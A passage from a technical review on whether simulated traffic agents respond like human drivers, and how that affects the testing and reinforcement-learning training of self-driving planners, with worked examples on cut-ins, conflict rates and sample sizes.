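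A changed ranking shows only that the new agents behave differently in ways that affect the planners. The lower correlation with replay scores, which Chang and colleagues took as a sign of realism, also shows only this.

The way planners are scored may also partly explain the score changes in both nuPlan studies, as Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. They argue that some measures penalise a planner for leaving the human's path, however well it drives. Their planner matched a replay of the human drive almost exactly on 16 safety and traffic rules, but scored 10 percentage points lower on two measures tied to the log. They tested it in a different simulator, so how much the scoring affected the nuPlan results is unknown.

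Researchers could settle which agents are more correct by comparing the agents' responses with those of people who face the same imposed manoeuvres, or by comparing planners' simulated results with their results on the road. *Sim2Val* (2025) reports the second kind of comparison. It replayed two seconds of each event from road tests of a self-driving vehicle, then simulated eight more in closed loop. Simulated and real measurements were highly correlated, but one of the measures was how well the vehicle kept to the centre of its lane, which depends little on how other road users respond. A test of traffic agents would need events in which the vehicle forces another road user to act.

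It would also need to compare absolute conflict rates. If a simulator produced one sixth of the real conflicts for every planner, its conflict rates would correlate perfectly with those on the road and rank the planners correctly, but every planner would look far too safe.

Such a comparison takes many trials. If 30% of one planner's cut-ins and 20% of another's lead to unresolved conflicts among people, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

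7.85 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8)/0.1² ≈ 290 cut-ins per planner

Most of these would have to take place on a test track or in a driving simulator.

Developers can report planners' scores in several kinds of traffic, as *Driving is a Game* (2025) does with replay, IDM cars and SMART agents. A ranking of planners that holds across all of them is more reassuring, though the agents could share an error. If the ranking changes, the choice of planner depends on which traffic responds most like human drivers, which is still unknown.

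### Training a planner among agents that respond wrongly

A planner trained by reinforcement learning can come to rely on its agents' mistakes. Take the invented scoring again, with 1 point for a completed cut-in and a loss of 5 for an unresolved conflict. If other drivers yield with probability p, the average reward for cutting in is

p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5

which is positive when p exceeds 0.83. Simulated agents yield 95% of the time, so training reinforces cutting in. Among people, who yield 70% of the time, the planner should wait.

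Training can then lead the planner into situations where the agents are even more wrong. Suppose people make room in a very tight gap only 30% of the time, but simulated agents do so 90% of the time. Cutting in still works in the simulator, so the planner learns to take tight gaps too. Out of 100 such cut-ins, 10 would end in unresolved conflicts in the simulator, compared with 70 among real drivers. The simulator now misses 60 conflicts, up from 25. A developer who measured the agents' error on ordinary cut-ins before training would underestimate its effect on the trained planner.

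*Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) shows that a planner's assumptions about whether other drivers will cooperate affect how it merges. A planner that searched ahead assuming every driver would cooperate chose more aggressive actions. One that assumed no driver would cooperate took the longest to merge and ran out of time most often.

Distelzweig and colleagues provide stronger evidence that planners adapt to their training traffic. They trained planners by self-play for 100 billion agent steps. A planner trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself. Its at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high among IDM cars, and further training brought no steady improvement. However, IDM cars aren't a standard for human behaviour either, and some of the extra collisions may have occurred because they ignore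 vehicles in the next lane.

The evidence from CaRL is more ambiguous. CaRL trained among IDM cars, and its score in dense lane changes fell from 66 to 29 when SMART agents replaced them. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute this drop to its training traffic. But the scores of two planners that had learned by imitation fell further, from 61 to 0, and CaRL's scores rose in lighter traffic, so the dense scenes may instead have become too difficult.

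*CarPlanner* (2025), which presents another planner trained by reinforcement learning, lists overfitting to the training environment as a general limitation of the method. Testing the planner among the agents it trained with would hide this overfitting, so the tests need different ones. Training among several kinds of agent also helps, but only if they make different mistakes. If they all yield too readily in tight gaps, the planner can still learn to rely on their yielding.
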